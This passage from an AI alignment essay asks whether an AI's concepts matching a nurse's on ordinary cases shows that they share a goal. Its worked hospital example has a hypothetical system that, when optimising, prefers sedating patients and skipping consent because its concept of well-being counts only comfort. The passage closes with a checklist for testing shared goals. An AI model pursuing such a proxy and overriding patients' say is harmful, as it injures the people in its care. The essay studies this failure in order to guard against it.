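If this is right, the publicity objection matters much less in practice, because a person and an AI system will have close counterparts for most of their concepts. The convergence studies give this view some support. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, an overview of this research, lists the Platonic Representation Hypothesis among the related work. *Convergence of abstractions* describes how developers might use such a result. They would find a model's own representation of human values and build a system that takes it as its target. The paper adds that this plan is far from sufficient for safety. The plan also treats representing human values and pursuing them as separate tasks, since a model that represented them perfectly would still need something to make it pursue them.

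AI systems are more likely to share some human concepts than others. Trees would be much the same if people had never existed, so any mind that studies forests has reason to form a concept like ours. Consent, by contrast, depends on human instincts, customs and law, and a mind could predict a great deal about a hospital without having the concept, particularly if patients seldom refuse anything. Even if the things people care about are natural abstractions, the relative weights people give them may not be.

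### The two best options

A more worrying problem is that agreement on ordinary cases is weak evidence of agreement on unusual ones, which a system tends to find when it searches hard for the best option. Suppose the nurse and the system each have a concept of well-being. The nurse scores how comfortable patients are and how much say they have in their own care, each from 0 to 10, and adds the two scores. The system scores only comfort and doubles it. Both count patients as doing well if the total is at least 10.

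The tester gives the nurse and the system 100 ordinary nights. On 98 of these, comfort and say are equal, because attentive staff provide both and overworked staff provide neither. There are 14 such nights at each level from 0 to 6, and the nurse and the system give the same total for each night. One of the other two nights has 5 for comfort and 4 for say, so the nurse gives it 9 and the system gives it 10. The other has 4 for comfort and 6 for say, so the nurse gives it 10 and the system gives it 8.

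They therefore agree about whether patients are doing well on 98 nights out of 100. Their totals have a correlation of 0.998, which the EPIC formula would turn into a distance of just 0.03. They even agree on which nights were best. Then the hospital asks the system to find a better way to run the ward, and it comes up with two plans:

| Option | Comfort | Say | Nurse's total | System's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
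| Best ordinary night | 6 | 6 | 12 | 12 |
| Extra staff to sit with patients | 9 | 9 | 18 | 18 |
| Light sedation for everyone, after asking them once | 10 | 3 | 13 | 20 |

Both plans score higher than every ordinary night under either concept, but the nurse prefers the extra staff and the system prefers the sedation. The system gains nothing from asking patients first, so it will skip asking if that takes any time. The score for say then falls to 0 and the nurse's total falls to 10, which is lower than on the ward's best ordinary nights.

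More probes of the same kind wouldn't have helped much. If one plan in 10,000 separates comfort from having a say this sharply, a random sample of 100 plans has about a 1% chance of including one. But a system that searches for the highest-scoring plan will select such a plan.

The natural abstraction hypothesis offers less protection here than we might hope. It predicts that minds will summarise whatever usually goes together, and on this ward comfort and having a say nearly always do. One number summarises both very well, and the nurse and the system could each have learned it. They would differ only over what the number stands for when a patient has one without the other, and on ordinary nights neither the nurse nor the system has much reason to settle that.

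A tester can look for the problem directly by asking the system to propose the plans it would score highest and having the nurse judge them. This finds disagreements that random probes miss, but only among plans that the system proposes and describes fairly. The nurse may also have no settled view of a plan unlike anything she has seen, and two nurses who agree about every ordinary night may disagree about it. Restricting the system to familiar options is safer, because there is some evidence that it agrees with her about those.

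### A checklist for shared goals

Before the hospital says that its system shares a goal with its nurses, the tester should be able to confirm each of these:

1. The claim says whose goal it is, which situations it covers and what use of the system it is for. Names replace words such as "I", "you" and "us".
2. On probes chosen in advance, and after correction for chance, the system's concepts match each nurse's about as well as the nurses' concepts match one another's.
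3. The key concepts pick out the same people, drugs and events on this ward.
4. Altering the system's internal state for refusal or harm changes its decisions in the way that a real refusal or injury changes a nurse's.
5. When the system has to act, it works towards the outcome and not against it, including on tasks where nobody has mentioned values.
6. It gives up other things for the outcome at roughly the rate a nurse would, and continues to do so when the task or the way of asking changes.
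7. Nurses have judged the options that the system itself scores highest, including some that no ward has tried.
8. Someone has repeated these checks since the developer last updated the system or the hospital last gave it new powers.
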